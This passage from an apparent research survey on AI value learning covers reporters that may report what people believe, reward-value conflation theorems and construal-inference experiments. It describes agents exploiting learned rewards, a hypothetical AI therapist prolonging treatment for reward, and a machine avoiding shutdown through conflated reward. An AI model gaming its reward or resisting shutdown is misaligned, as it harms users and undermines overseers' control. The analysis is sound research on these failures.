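Favouring the simpler reporter may not help, because translating the internal state of a very large and sophisticated predictor could take a complicated program. A strong preference for simplicity might then rule out the reporter people want.

The same ambiguity affects the preference for staying in control. A reporter that has learned to output what people would believe will report that users are in control whenever they would think so. That answer is false if they have been manipulated without noticing, which is the situation they needed the reporter for.

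### Would an automatic translator have to know our values?

A group of alignment researchers assumed this problem had been solved and asked what would follow. The assumed solution, an *automated ontology identifier*, takes a predictor and a finite set of labelled examples from an "easy set" of cases that people can judge perfectly. It returns a reporter that is guaranteed never to answer "yes" when the truth is "no", although it may answer "no" when the truth is "yes". The reporter is also guaranteed to answer "yes" in at least one case outside the easy set.

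The procedure can be repeated, which makes these demands less modest than they seem. Since every "yes" is correct, people can add the new case to the easy set, train another predictor on a different task or different sensor data, and look for another reporter. The combined system answers "yes" whenever any of its reporters does, so every "yes" is still correct. If a useful predictor can be found for every larger easy set, the process can stop only when the system answers all cases correctly. The researchers did not prove that it would ever reach that point.

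The researchers found this result suspicious because extending a concept to an unfamiliar case often depends on what people want from it. For example, the organisers of a paragliding event distinguished licensed from unlicensed pilots, but then a very experienced pilot arrived from abroad without a local licence. The organisers could reasonably have extended the distinction in several ways, and they chose one according to their goals. But the training examples for an ontology identifier are answers to factual questions and contain nothing about values, so it is unclear how the identifier could learn to extend concepts the way people would want, or when to stop extending them. The researchers suspected that no such identifier could exist, but they had no proof and described their formal definitions as clumsy.

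Several readers thought the information came from the assumptions. One pointed out that the argument assumes every case has a correct answer, which already settles how to extend the concept. A reporter could instead output "ambiguous" when a diamond has been taken apart and reassembled, and a planner could choose plans under which the diamond is unambiguously safe. Another objected that the argument starts with only cases that have clear answers but reaches its puzzling conclusion about cases that don't. The assumption that a useful predictor can always be found is much less plausible once unclear cases are included, so it is unsurprising that it leads to a strange conclusion. A third expected the process to stop early, after covering many cases that have clear answers but that people can't label themselves.

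The researchers replied with the case of a pet dog. Suppose a robot surgeon turns the dog's whole body into its mirror image, down to the molecules. All its organs work, and an owner who knew no biochemistry would say it was healthy, but it starves because it can't digest any food on Earth. Mirroring a diamond would make no difference to its owner. Moving or rotating either one is harmless, so how could a system determine that mirroring is harmless for the diamond and fatal for the dog without information about what people value in each?

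The objection about ambiguous cases seems right as a criticism of the formal argument. The dog example is more troubling, because the owner's question has a clear answer in ordinary cases and the owner wouldn't realise that this case was different. The owner wants the dog to live, and asks whether its organs are sound to find out whether it will. That works only because dogs with sound organs can normally eat. A system would have reason to warn the owner if it had stored the question along with its purpose and could predict what the surgery would do to digestion, but not if it had only the labelled examples of healthy dogs.

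## Theorems on mistaking means for ends

A learner can have the right states and still mistake a state's value for its reward. In the kitchen example, *nothing*, *cocoa* and *cake* have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1 for a shopper who wants only cake. Suppose an assistant learns these numbers correctly but treats them as rewards. If it has cocoa and bakes at once, it expects 0.9 for the cocoa and a discounted 0.9 for the cake, a total of 1.8, with no reward after that. If it never uses the cocoa, it expects 0.9 at every step, for a discounted total of 9, so it will never bake.

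### Conflating reward and value

Marklund and colleagues call this mistake *conflation*. They judge a policy by its average reward per step over an unlimited time, and write $r_*$ for the highest average that any policy achieves. The value $V_*(s)$ is the total amount by which an agent that starts in $s$ and acts optimally can expect to exceed this average. A learned reward $\hat r$ conflates the true reward $r$ with value if

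$$c\,\hat r + k = (1-\beta)\,r + \beta V_*$$

for some $c > 0$, some $k$, and some $\beta$ greater than 0 and at most 1. The constants $c$ and $k$ only rescale and shift the learned reward, which doesn't change the policies it favours. The number $\beta$ is the degree of conflation. When it is close to 0, the learned reward is almost correct, and when it is 1, the learner has mistaken value for reward completely.

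The main example has three states: a common state with a reward of 0, a means with a reward of −1, and a goal with a large reward $M$. The agent can move or stay. Moving from the common state reaches the means with a small probability $\epsilon$ and otherwise fails. Moving from the means always reaches the goal, and from the goal the agent returns to the common state. Staying keeps the agent in the common state or at the means.

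Let $M = 20$ and $\epsilon = 1/50$. An agent that always moves spends an average of 50 steps in the common state, one at the means and one at the goal, so it earns 19 points every 52 steps. Now suppose the learned reward is correct except that it gives the means +1 instead of −1.

| Policy | True average reward | Learned average reward |
|---|---|---|
| Keep moving, and so cycle to the goal | 19/52 ≈ 0.37 | 21/52 ≈ 0.40 |
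| Go to the means and stay there | −1 | 1 |
| Stay in the common state | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises the learned reward goes to the means and stays there. Its average true reward is −1, the lowest any policy can get.

The learned reward in the table conflates reward and value to a degree of only about 0.10, but with these numbers any degree above about 0.07 makes the agent stay. The means has a reward of −1, but its value is 18.3 points above that of the common state because an agent at the means has finished waiting and is one step from the goal. Mixing even a small share of that value into the reward makes the means look attractive in itself. When $M$ is large and $\epsilon$ is small, the threshold is roughly $1/M + \epsilon$, so it can be arbitrarily close to zero.

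According to the paper's first theorem, if the degree of conflation stays above some fixed minimum, however small, then for a large enough $M$ and a small enough $\epsilon$ every policy that is optimal for the learned reward has a true average of −1. For a minimum of 0.1, the proof requires $M$ above 900 and $\epsilon$ below 1/30. The example shows that much milder conditions can be enough.

The theorem covers only this three-state world. Marklund and colleagues expect similar failures wherever the agent can't return often to states with high reward and can easily remain in states that have high value but a reward well below average. They also think real learned rewards will rarely be an exact mixture of reward and value, and they leave a more realistic definition for future work.

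### How choices turn value into reward

Conflation can arise from a standard way of learning rewards, in which people watch pairs of short clips and choose the one they prefer from each pair. The learner assumes that people add up the rewards of the states in each clip, and that the probability of choosing a clip is $\sigma(d)$, where $d$ is that clip's total minus the other's and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ is the logistic function.

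But people usually also consider what will happen after the clip ends. A chess player who wants only to win will prefer a clip in which the opponent loses a queen. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, therefore proposed that people score a clip by its *bootstrapped return*, which is the reward collected along the way plus the value of the final state:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t) + V(s_T).$$

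Suppose that every pair of clips shows two different single steps from the same state $s_0$, one to $s_1$ and the other to $s_1'$. The reward of $s_0$ counts equally for both clips and cancels, so the person chooses the first with probability $\sigma(V(s_1) - V(s_1'))$. The learner believes that this probability is $\sigma(\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1'))$. To fit the choices, it has to set

$$\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1') = V(s_1) - V(s_1').$$

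If the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, they determine the difference in learned reward between every pair of states. The second theorem of Marklund and colleagues is that, with unlimited data, the learned reward equals the value function plus a constant. The degree of conflation is then 1, and collecting more data would only increase the learner's confidence in the wrong reward.

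In the three-state world, the person almost always prefers a step from the common state to the means over a failed attempt to leave. They value a step from the means to the goal only 1.37 more than a step spent waiting at the means, so they choose the goal about 80 percent of the time. If they had judged only the rewards on screen, the difference would have been 21 and they would have chosen the goal practically every time. From the person's actual choices, the learner infers that being at the means is nearly as good as being at the goal.

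The third theorem shows that if the person's values are correct and the comparisons are of this kind, an agent given this learned reward stays at the means and earns −1 whenever $M > (1+\epsilon+\epsilon^2)/(1-\epsilon^2)$. With $\epsilon = 1/50$, the threshold is about 1.02. Cycling to the goal is worthwhile only if $M$ is above 1, so the agent fails in almost every case where the person wants it to go anywhere. With longer clips, the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value instead of pure value, but the first theorem shows that a mixture can be just as harmful.

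Marklund and colleagues give two imaginary cases that are closer to real uses. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking them to resist a compulsion, for a minute at first and then for longer. It learns its reward from people's choices between transcripts of professional sessions, so it probably gets some reward for each short success. Because a cured patient stops coming and the reward ends, the therapist could earn the most reward by asking for one-minute abstentions indefinitely.

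In the second case, a person's goal is for a machine to shut down. Steps towards shutting down are useful to that person, so a learner that conflates reward and value will reward the machine for taking them. This gives the machine a reason to stay on and keep taking them. It would stay on because it had misinterpreted an instruction to shut down, whereas the usual argument is that a machine will avoid shutdown because it can't pursue its goals once it is off.

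### The top of the ladder

The best-known example comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018), which trained agents on nine games without showing them the score. A neural network learned a reward function from up to 6,800 comparisons between 1.7-second clips, and the agents also had recordings of an expert player. To test the learned rewards, the researchers stopped updating the reward networks from successful runs and used them to train new agents from scratch. In three games (Hero, Private Eye and Montezuma's Revenge), the new agents found loopholes that raised their learned reward while their real scores collapsed.

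In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a video of one of these agents, Marklund and colleagues found that the learned reward was high as the agent climbed the ladder. The agent then stayed at the top. This resembles the three-state world because the agent can stay on the top rung indefinitely, while completing the level ends the game and stops any further reward.

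The case supports the claim that conflation is harmful, but it probably did not arise as the second theorem describes. Most of the comparisons in the experiment came from a program that looked up the game's true score and did not take later points into account. In Montezuma's Revenge, training with human comparisons failed, so the network from a successful run almost certainly learned from the program. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to imprecise timing. A comparison between whole clips doesn't show which moment earned the points, so the network can assign some of the reward to the moments just before it.

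The human comparisons from the same study match the theorem more closely. The researchers told the annotators to judge only the outcome visible in each clip, but the annotators tried to guide the agent anyway. In Pong and Breakout, they favoured hitting the ball over scoring points, so it was sometimes worthwhile for the agent to drop the ball to get an easy hit after the restart. Ibarz and colleagues say such feedback creates "reward pits" that trap agents in repetitive behaviour.

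In these experiments, exploitation persisted only when the reward network was frozen. If people kept comparing new clips during training, they could mark the fruitless behaviour as bad once it appeared. This is a practical defence where people can recognise the failure, but it would work less well for the therapist, whose sessions would each look reasonable.

### Bonuses that cancel around a loop

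Designers often add bonuses for useful intermediate steps, because an agent learns slowly if its only reward is at the end. Whether this is a mistake depends on how they assign the bonuses. In 1998, Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for moving closer to a goal, and it learned to circle the goal at varying distances, collecting the bonus on each approach.

*Potential-based shaping* avoids this. The designer chooses a function $\Phi$, called a potential, that says how promising each state is, and adds to the reward for each transition from $s$ to $s'$ the difference

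$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

The potential of a state that ends the task must be zero. Ng, Harada and Russell proved in 1999 that adding $F$ never changes which policies are optimal. The reason is that the terms cancel in pairs when we add up the discounted bonuses:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

Every course of action from $s_0$ therefore gains or loses the same amount. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) notes that this holds for any transition probabilities.

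The three-state world has no discounting, so we can use $V_*$ as the potential. The agent receives a bonus of 18.27 for reaching the means and another 1.37 for reaching the goal, then loses 19.63 when it returns to the common state. These sum to zero, apart from rounding. Staying at the means earns no bonus, so the agent gets −1 per step and has no reason to remain. Rewarding the agent for changes in $V_*$ is therefore harmless, although giving it $V_*$ as a reward for being in a state ruined its behavior.

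The learner in the second theorem assigns rewards to single states, so it cannot record that the means is good to reach but not to occupy. A learner that scored transitions could record this, but comparisons between steps from the same state would not determine how much to subtract for leaving that state. That subtraction is the part of $F$ that makes the rewards around the loop cancel.

The *advantage* of an action, a related quantity, measures how much worse the action is than the best one available. In the example, every step of the cycle has an advantage of zero, and staying at the means has an advantage of −1.37. An agent that received exact advantages as rewards would behave correctly. However, according to Marklund and colleagues, W. Bradley Knox and his colleagues found that agents trained on learned approximations of the advantage did badly in several tasks, so ordinary learning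 errors may be enough to make an agent behave incorrectly.

### What behaviour cannot identify

Several rewards can fit the same behaviour, partly because watching someone act optimally can't reveal whether their reward includes shaping. Skalse and colleagues consider a data source good enough for a purpose if any two rewards that would produce the same data would also serve that purpose equally well. By this standard, uncertainty about shaping doesn't matter when the purpose is to find an optimal policy.

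Uncertainty about whether someone values an action as a means or as an end may matter when the environment changes. Suppose baking produces a good cake nine times out of ten and a burnt one otherwise, and nothing happens afterwards. One shopper gets a reward of 1 from a good cake and nothing from a burnt one. Another enjoys baking itself, and gets 0.9 from it even if the cake burns. Both expect 0.9 from baking, so they will behave identically. If the oven deteriorates until half the cakes burn, baking is worth only 0.5 to the first shopper but still 0.9 to the second. Skalse and colleagues call the change from one shopper's reward to the other's an *$S'$-redistribution*, which moves reward between the possible results of an action while keeping the expected reward the same under the original odds.

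More varied data can reduce the ambiguity, such as behaviour in several environments with different transition probabilities. A person's choice between a clip of a good cake and a clip of a burnt one also reveals which shopper they are. Both methods require knowing how the person's behaviour depends on what they want.

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, consider the case without that link. They model a person as a reward function $R$ and a *planner* $p$, which turns any reward function into a policy and contains all the person's skill and biases. The learner knows the environment and the person's whole policy $\pi$, and must find a pair with $p(R) = \pi$. Every reward function has some planner that produces $\pi$ from it, so this condition rules out no reward function.

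One might hope to exclude absurd pairs by preferring simple explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann show that this fails, measuring simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the pair. Once we have the policy, it takes very little extra code to write down any of these explanations:

- The person wants nothing and follows $\pi$ regardless.
- The person gets a reward for each action that $\pi$ prescribes, and always takes the action with the highest immediate reward.
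- The person gets a penalty for each of those actions, and always takes the action with the lowest immediate reward.

In any reasonable programming language, these explanations are nearly as short as the shortest possible one. The sensible explanation also has a mirror image of about the same length, in which the person wants the opposite and plans to fail. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible explanation is much longer because it has to describe human biases in detail.

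The most extreme way to treat means as ends is to explain each action by a reward for that action. Under this explanation, the shopper buys cocoa and bakes for their own sake. This predicts everything the shopper does in the present kitchen, but it gives the shopper no reason to stop buying cocoa when the cake deliveries begin.

Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that a learner needs *normative assumptions* about what people are likely to want or what counts as a mistake, and that observation alone can't supply these assumptions. They point out that people often agree about one another's preferences and errors, so people must share some such assumptions. The result therefore shows only that a general preference for simplicity is not enough to learn values, not that learning them is impossible.

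Later work has mostly examined how accurate the assumptions have to be. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study three standard models of behaviour: perfect optimality, the exponential choice rule from the background section, and a model in which the person also values randomness in their own actions. For each model, they characterise exactly how ambiguous the reward remains, and give necessary and sufficient conditions for a person to depart from the model without misleading the learner about the reward. They think researchers can't completely remove ambiguity and modelling error, except perhaps in very narrow domains.

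Skalse and Abate cite a 2021 study by Chan and colleagues, who found in experiments that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, but that the errors shrink as the model improves. In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn people's biases from data instead of assuming them, and met serious practical difficulties. The three-state world shows that a learned reward can be wrong by a small amount, in a single state, and still produce the worst possible behaviour, so the size of the error in the reward may be a poor measure of success.

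### Learning anticipated value separately

If people score clips by bootstrapped return, the learner can assume this when it interprets their choices. Marklund and Van Roy fit two functions to the choices: a reward $r$ for what happens in the clip and a value $V$ for what the person expects afterwards. The agent then pursues $r$ and ignores $V$, which was included only to explain the choices.

The two functions are separable because reward accumulates throughout a clip but anticipated value counts only at the end. Suppose two clips in the three-state world both end at the goal. In the first, the agent waits at the means for a step before going to the goal, and in the second it arrives at the means from the common state. The final values cancel. The total reward is −2 in the first clip and −1 in the second, so the person chooses the second with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 73 percent. Someone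 who liked being at the means for its own sake would tend to choose the first.

Their *Alignment Theorem* shows that this always works if some reward function expresses the person's preferences over complete futures and the person judges each clip by imagining a particular way for it to continue. Any pair $(r, V)$ that matches the person's preferences between clips then contains a correct $r$, even if the imagined continuation is wrong. A shopper who doesn't know that the oven is broken will overvalue cocoa, but the error goes into $V$ and doesn't change the reward for cake. A learner that assumes people judge clips by advantage needs information about their beliefs about the environment, or it will attribute their errors to their goals.

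The theorem also assumes that the person expects the effects of any clip to fade eventually. This makes it hard to apply to irreversible events, such as permanently losing control of a machine.

Marklund and Van Roy tested the method on a five-by-five grid with two simulated people who both want a robot to reach the top right corner. One wrongly believes that the robot can leave the grid on one side and reappear on the other, and so places a high value on all the corners. The two make different choices, but the learner recovered the same reward from both. With clips of three states, it needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1, for rewards that range from 0 to 1. Larger anticipated values made learning slower, and comparing only clips that end in the same state made it faster.

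These simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the experiment tests the algorithm and not the theory of human choice. The remaining error may also matter. In the three-state world, rewards run from −1 to 20, so an error of 0.1 on the same relative scale is 2.1 points. That could raise the reward for the means from −1 to 1.1, and the agent would then stay there. Marklund and colleagues similarly warn that perfect separation may be too difficult.

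The method still works if people judge clips only by what is on the screen, because the learner can then set $V$ to zero. If people judge clips by advantage and have false beliefs, the method fails, and so do the alternatives that Marklund and Van Roy consider.

The person and the learner may disagree about the transition rules but must share an ontology, because the theorem defines $r$ and $V$ on one finite set of states that both can observe. If the person cares about something this set leaves out, such as whose turn it was to clean the kitchen, neither function can represent it. Marklund and Van Roy call the shared set of states a strong assumption and expect it can be relaxed.

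### Deriving values from other values

Setting aside $V$ protects the agent from conflation, but it also discards the person's instrumental preferences. In *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values*, the philosopher Paul de Font-Reaulx proposes that a learner should infer a person's basic values and then derive their other values from those. He is concerned that people care about far more outcomes than they get to act on. For example, he is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin would not want a scorpion in the bedroom. He has never seen this person encounter one, but he infers it from things nearly everyone values, such as health.

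A utility function can record that someone likes being vaccinated and likes not having the flu, but it can't record that they like the first because of the second. De Font-Reaulx would use a causal network of outcomes instead. The value of an outcome $o$ is its intrinsic reward plus its effect on other outcomes:

$$V(o) = r(o) + \sum_i \text{Impact}(o, x_i).$$

The impact of $o$ on $x$ is the expected value of what happens regarding $x$ if $o$ occurs, minus its expected value if $o$ doesn't occur:

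$$\begin{aligned}\text{Impact}(o,x) ={}& V(x)P(x \mid o) + V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid o)\\ &- V(x)P(x \mid \neg o) - V(\neg x)P(\neg x \mid \neg o).\end{aligned}$$

Suppose that having the flu is worth −10 to his imaginary patient Miriam and avoiding it is worth 0. She thinks her chance of catching it is 5 percent with the vaccine and 20 percent without. Being vaccinated is then worth $-0.5 - (-2) = 1.5$ to her. If she learns that she is already immune, it is worth nothing. (The sum should include only the direct effects of $o$. The value of avoiding the flu already includes whatever that makes possible, such as going to work, and listing those effects separately would count them twice.)

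A learner can also reason in the other direction. If it sees Miriam get the vaccine, it can infer that she values being vaccinated, and from this that she probably wants to avoid the flu. It would also infer that people probably want to avoid unprecedented catastrophes, because these would destroy many things people are known to value, even though no one has had the chance to avoid one.

De Font-Reaulx proposes this representation but does not test it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result still applies, because each step from a means to an end assumes that the person reasons sensibly. He presents that assumption as well supported by research on the brain. If so, it could be the kind of assumption that Armstrong and Mindermann say a learner needs.

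De Font-Reaulx's proposal requires more shared ontology than the choice model does. The probabilities in the formula are Miriam's own, so the learner needs her outcomes, the causal links she sees between them, and the strength she gives each link. He leaves open what an AI should do when those links are wrong, as with someone who smokes only because they believe it is harmless. The AI could substitute its own, more accurate probabilities and conclude that this person would be better off not smoking, but only if its model contains outcomes that match those in the smoker's model.

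## Experiments that infer a person's model of the task along with their goals

Some smokers believe that smoking is harmless, while others know the risk and accept it. To tell them apart, a learner has to infer what each person believes as well as what they want. Researchers have tried this joint inference in mazes, driving simulators and conversations. Much of the work relies on evidence that people plan with simplified models of their tasks.

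### People leave things out when they plan

Ho, Abel and colleagues (2021), in *People construct simplified mental representations to plan*, which *Nature* published in 2022, call such a simplified model a *construal*. In their theory, a person picks out some of the cause-and-effect relationships in a task and plans as if the rest did not exist. The states, actions and utilities stay the same, and only the transition rules become simpler. A construal $c$ has the value

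$$\text{VOR}(c) = U(\pi_c) - |c|.$$

Here $\pi_c$ is the best plan according to the construal, $U(\pi_c)$ is how well that plan works in the real task, and $|c|$ is the number of relationships the person has to keep in mind.

In a maze, each obstacle adds one relationship: moving into it gets you nowhere. Suppose each step loses one point, the discount factor is 0.99, and an obstacle blocks a ten-step route to the goal while a clear route takes 14 steps. Someone who leaves out the obstacle plans the short route and pushes against the obstacle forever, scoring a discounted total of −100. Someone who includes it takes the clear route and scores about −13, minus one point for the mental effort. Including an obstacle in an unused corner also subtracts a point but doesn't change the plan, so the best construal omits it.

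To test the theory, Ho and colleagues had 161 people each steer a dot through 12 mazes with seven obstacles apiece. After each maze, participants saw each obstacle highlighted in turn and rated, on an eight-point scale, how aware of it they had been. The theory had already assigned each of the 84 obstacles a probability of being in the construal. Obstacles with a probability above one half were much more likely to get high awareness ratings than the others (effect size $w = 0.52$, $p < 0.00001$).

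People may remember whatever is near their path, so the researchers designed more mazes with obstacles that were far from the best route but relevant to choosing it. The obstacles disappeared once the participant began to move. Afterwards, 78 participants were asked which of two places had held an obstacle, and the theory predicted both their accuracy and their confidence. The theory still improved the predictions after the researchers controlled for what two other groups remembered. One group looked at the same patterns while waiting for a red dot to appear, and the other followed a trail of breadcrumbs along an earlier participant's path without having to plan.

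These results suggest that what people overlook depends on their goal, so someone who wanted to reach a different square in the same maze would plan with a different model. A value learner would therefore be wrong to treat a person's mistakes as the random slips that $\beta$ describes in the standard choice rule.

How people find good construals is less clear. Ho and colleagues calculated theirs by planning with every possible subset of obstacles (128 subsets for seven obstacles). They don't suggest that the mind works this way. Chen, Cheyette and colleagues (2026), in *"Just in Time" World Modeling Supports Human Planning and Reasoning*, point out that testing each construal against the full maze takes more work than planning with all the obstacles. In their alternative, a person imagines moving through the maze step by step, looks just ahead for obstacles, and adds to the construal only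 the ones that get in the way.

The just-in-time theory and the original theory predicted what people remembered almost equally well in one of Ho's memory tests, with correlations of 0.95 and 0.93. They differed more in two experiments where participants had to uncover hidden obstacles with the mouse while planning. The just-in-time theory's predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with the share of people who uncovered each obstacle, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for the original theory. If Chen and colleagues are right, two people with the same goal can end up with different models of the task just because they first thought of different routes. A learner then couldn't infer a person's model from their goal alone.

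### Inferring the reward and the construal together

Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment*, add construals to Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning. Their learner considers pairs, each made up of a reward function $R$ and a set of transition rules $\tilde T$ that the person might be planning with. Given a record $D$ of the person's states and actions, the probability of a pair is proportional to its prior probability times its likelihood:

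$$p(R, \tilde T \mid D) \propto p(R, \tilde T)\,p(D \mid R, \tilde T).$$

The likelihood is the probability of the actions for someone who wanted $R$ and believed $\tilde T$. A standard learner fixes $\tilde T$ at the true rules $T$ and infers only $R$. This assumption led the learner in Taylor's argument to treat a mistaken belief as a preference.

To find out how much harm the assumption could do, Rane and colleagues compare the policies that the two learners arrive at. When both policies run in the real task, the difference in their value is at most

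$$\frac{\gamma\,|R|^{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2} \cdot \max_{s,a} \left\lVert T(\cdot \mid s,a) - \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a) \right\rVert_1,$$

where $|R|^{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty. The last factor is the largest disagreement between the true rules and the person's rules about any one action. The risk therefore rises with the stakes, with the size of the person's mistake, and especially with how far ahead the person looks. Raising $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99 makes the limit 110 times higher.

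This bound can't be tight for large mistakes, although Rane and colleagues call it tight. Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, rewards lie between −1 and 1, and the person wrongly believes that one open door is locked. The bound is then 180, but no two policies in such a task can differ in value by more than 20. The formula shows which conditions make the mistake dangerous, but only an experiment can show that the harm occurs.

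In one example, Alice wants coffee and prefers a bakery to a fast-food restaurant. The bakery is in a closed courtyard that can only be reached through an unlocked building. If Alice doesn't know the building is unlocked, she will go to the restaurant. An observer who assumes she knows will conclude that she likes the restaurant better.

The researchers turned this into a set of mazes with a pink goal, a yellow goal and large blue blocks. Some squares in the blocks are lighter blue *notches* that a walker can pass through. Each simulated walker either knew about the notches or treated every block as solid, and preferred either the pink or the yellow goal. Each of the four kinds of walker went through three mazes.

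The hard case is a walker who prefers pink and doesn't know about notches. This walker went to the pink goal in the one maze where an open path led to it, and to the yellow goal in the other two. The standard learner inferred with high confidence that the walker preferred yellow, while the joint learner correctly inferred a preference for pink. In the two cases where the walker knew about notches, the learners did equally well.

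A simplified calculation shows why. Suppose a walker who believes that both goals are within reach goes to the preferred one 95 percent of the time, and a walker who sees only one reachable goal always goes there. The probabilities of the observed sequence (pink, yellow, yellow) are then:

| Walker | Probability of pink, yellow, yellow |
|---|---|
| knows about notches, prefers pink | 0.95 × 0.05 × 0.05 ≈ 0.002 |
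| knows about notches, prefers yellow | 0.05 × 0.95 × 0.95 ≈ 0.045 |
| doesn't know, prefers pink | 0.95 × 1 × 1 = 0.95 |
| doesn't know, prefers yellow | 0.05 × 1 × 1 = 0.05 |

The standard learner considers only the first two rows, and so gives yellow a probability of 0.95. The joint learner, which starts with equal odds on all four rows, gives pink a probability of 0.91. Its result depends on the maze with the open path, because that is the only one in which this walker had a choice. With the other two mazes alone, the joint learner would give yellow a probability of about 0.65, while the standard learner would give it more than 0.99. Modelling the person's beliefs can't supply evidence about preferences that the person never had a chance to act on, but it does keep the learner from becoming nearly certain about them.

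### How well people do at the same task

Rane and colleagues also showed the walks to 100 people and asked whether each walker knew about the notches and which goal the walker preferred. In the hard case, 70 percent of participants correctly answered that the walker preferred pink. In the other three cases, 98 or 99 percent got the preference right. The participants' answers correlated with the joint learner's at 0.970 ($p = 0.029$) and with the standard learner's at 0.757 ($p = 0.242$).

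These correlations are weak evidence because each rests on only four points, one per kind of walker. A rough 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.13 to almost 1 for the joint learner and from −0.75 to 0.99 for the standard one, so the correlations alone don't show that people resemble one learner more than the other. The 70 percent figure is more informative, because most people gave the answer that the standard learner confidently rejected, and a majority this large would be very unlikely if they were guessing.

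The instructions had helped them a good deal, however, by explaining that some walkers might not pay attention to the notches and that everyone would go to their preferred colour if they thought it was accessible. The participants therefore began with the same two construals as the joint learner and much the same rule for connecting beliefs with choices, and 30 percent still got the hard case wrong. The study shows that people can use a short list of possible misunderstandings to interpret someone's behaviour, but it doesn't test whether they, or a machine, could come up with the list. Rane and colleagues agree that a hand-coded set of construals would be inadequate in the real world, where a person might overlook countless features.

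### Drivers who overlook ice

*Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) applies the same idea to driving in a larger study. The learner is given the driver's goals and has to infer what the driver tends to ignore. On a small grid, reaching the goal earns 100 points, hitting a parked car loses 100, and a car on ice slips sideways with probability 0.4.

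The first step was to check whether a learner that infers only rewards could explain a simulated driver who often overlooks ice. The learner could add a bonus for driving on ice and adjust how random and how patient it assumed the driver to be. Even its best fit was noisier than the simulated driver and sometimes missed the goal. The driver had used two ice patches about equally often, but the fitted policy mostly avoided one of them. A more elaborate reward function might have fitted better, since the learner could use only a few kinds of bonus, but it would have attributed to the driver a preference for particular patches of ice.

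Banerjee and colleagues then simulated 1,000 drivers with different habits of attention. From 125 trips each, their learner could usually infer how strongly a driver tended to ignore ice or traffic cones, but it was much worse at detecting a tendency to ignore parked cars. The penalty for hitting a parked car is so large that these drivers notice parked cars whatever their habits, so the tendency rarely affects what they do. The most dangerous habits of inattention may therefore be among the hardest to infer from ordinary behaviour.

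The method also worked for simulated drivers in ten real traffic scenes from a public dataset by the self-driving car company Waymo. Twelve minutes of driving was enough to estimate each driver's habits. But the researchers chose the possible habits in advance and tested no human drivers, so the result mainly shows that the calculation is feasible in realistic scenes.

### Subgoals that people don't think to mention

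A mistaken or incomplete model can also affect what people ask for. Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues (2026), in *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models*, consider a tourist who asks an assistant for a plan for getting to an art museum. The tourist doesn't know that the city has a metro and expects to travel above ground through the city centre. They would like to see the centre but don't say so, because as far as they know every route goes through it. The assistant knows that some roads are closed and sends them by metro, so they reach the museum without seeing the centre.

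A state is a *bottleneck* if every path from the start to the goal passes through it. The river crossing and the centre are bottlenecks in the tourist's model, but not in the assistant's. Tulli and colleagues define an *implicit subgoal* as a bottleneck in the person's model that the person wants to visit on the way. This lets the assistant guess what the person might have left unsaid without knowing exactly what they believe.

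The assistant starts with a set of models that the person might have. All of them share the assistant's states, actions and stated goal, and differ only in their transition rules. To test whether a state is a bottleneck in one of them, the assistant imagines a penalty for visiting that state which outweighs the reward for reaching the goal. If the best plan still has a positive value, some route avoids the state, so it isn't a bottleneck. (The set of models may be infinite. But replacing each chance outcome with a separate action that always produces it leaves the bottlenecks unchanged, and only finitely many models of that kind exist.)

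The assistant pools the bottlenecks from all the models and looks for the largest combinations of them that it can achieve together. If it can achieve them all, it does so without asking anything. Otherwise it has to question the person, and it plans its questions to minimize the number it expects to ask. Tulli and colleagues prove that it should begin with the bottlenecks it can't achieve at all. It can't avoid asking about these, because no plan will succeed if the person wants even one of them.

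Suppose the river bridge is closed but the metro stops in the city centre. The assistant asks whether the tourist needs to cross the bridge. If so, it reports that no suitable plan exists. If not, it plans a metro journey with a stop in the centre, without needing to ask about the centre.

This tourist wants to see the centre for its own sake, but wants to cross the bridge only to reach the museum. Both are bottlenecks, so the assistant can't tell from the structure of the tourist's model which is the end and which is the means. It finds out about the bridge by asking. It includes the centre to be safe, and would also take a tourist there who had no interest in it. This treats a possible means as an end, but here the only harm is a detour.

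### Fewer questions, at a price

Tulli and colleagues compared their method with asking about every bottleneck, using 20 possible human models in several small grid worlds. With 36 squares, their method needed 3.2 to 4.3 questions on average, while the exhaustive approach needed 3.7 to 7.7. With 64 squares, their method needed 3.2 questions rather than 11.6 in three of the four worlds. In the fourth, a grid divided into four rooms, both methods needed 3.2. Preparing the questions for 64 squares took more than five minutes on a powerful server, so the exact method would need faster approximations to plan a route through a real city.

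They also showed 54 people two robots, one that asked a single well-chosen question and one that asked about everything. Overall, 68.5 percent said they would rather buy the first ($p = 0.009$). In a tour-guide scenario, where the second robot asked 22 questions, 20 of 28 people preferred the first. In an office scenario, where the second robot asked only five, 17 of 26 did, which is not statistically significant.

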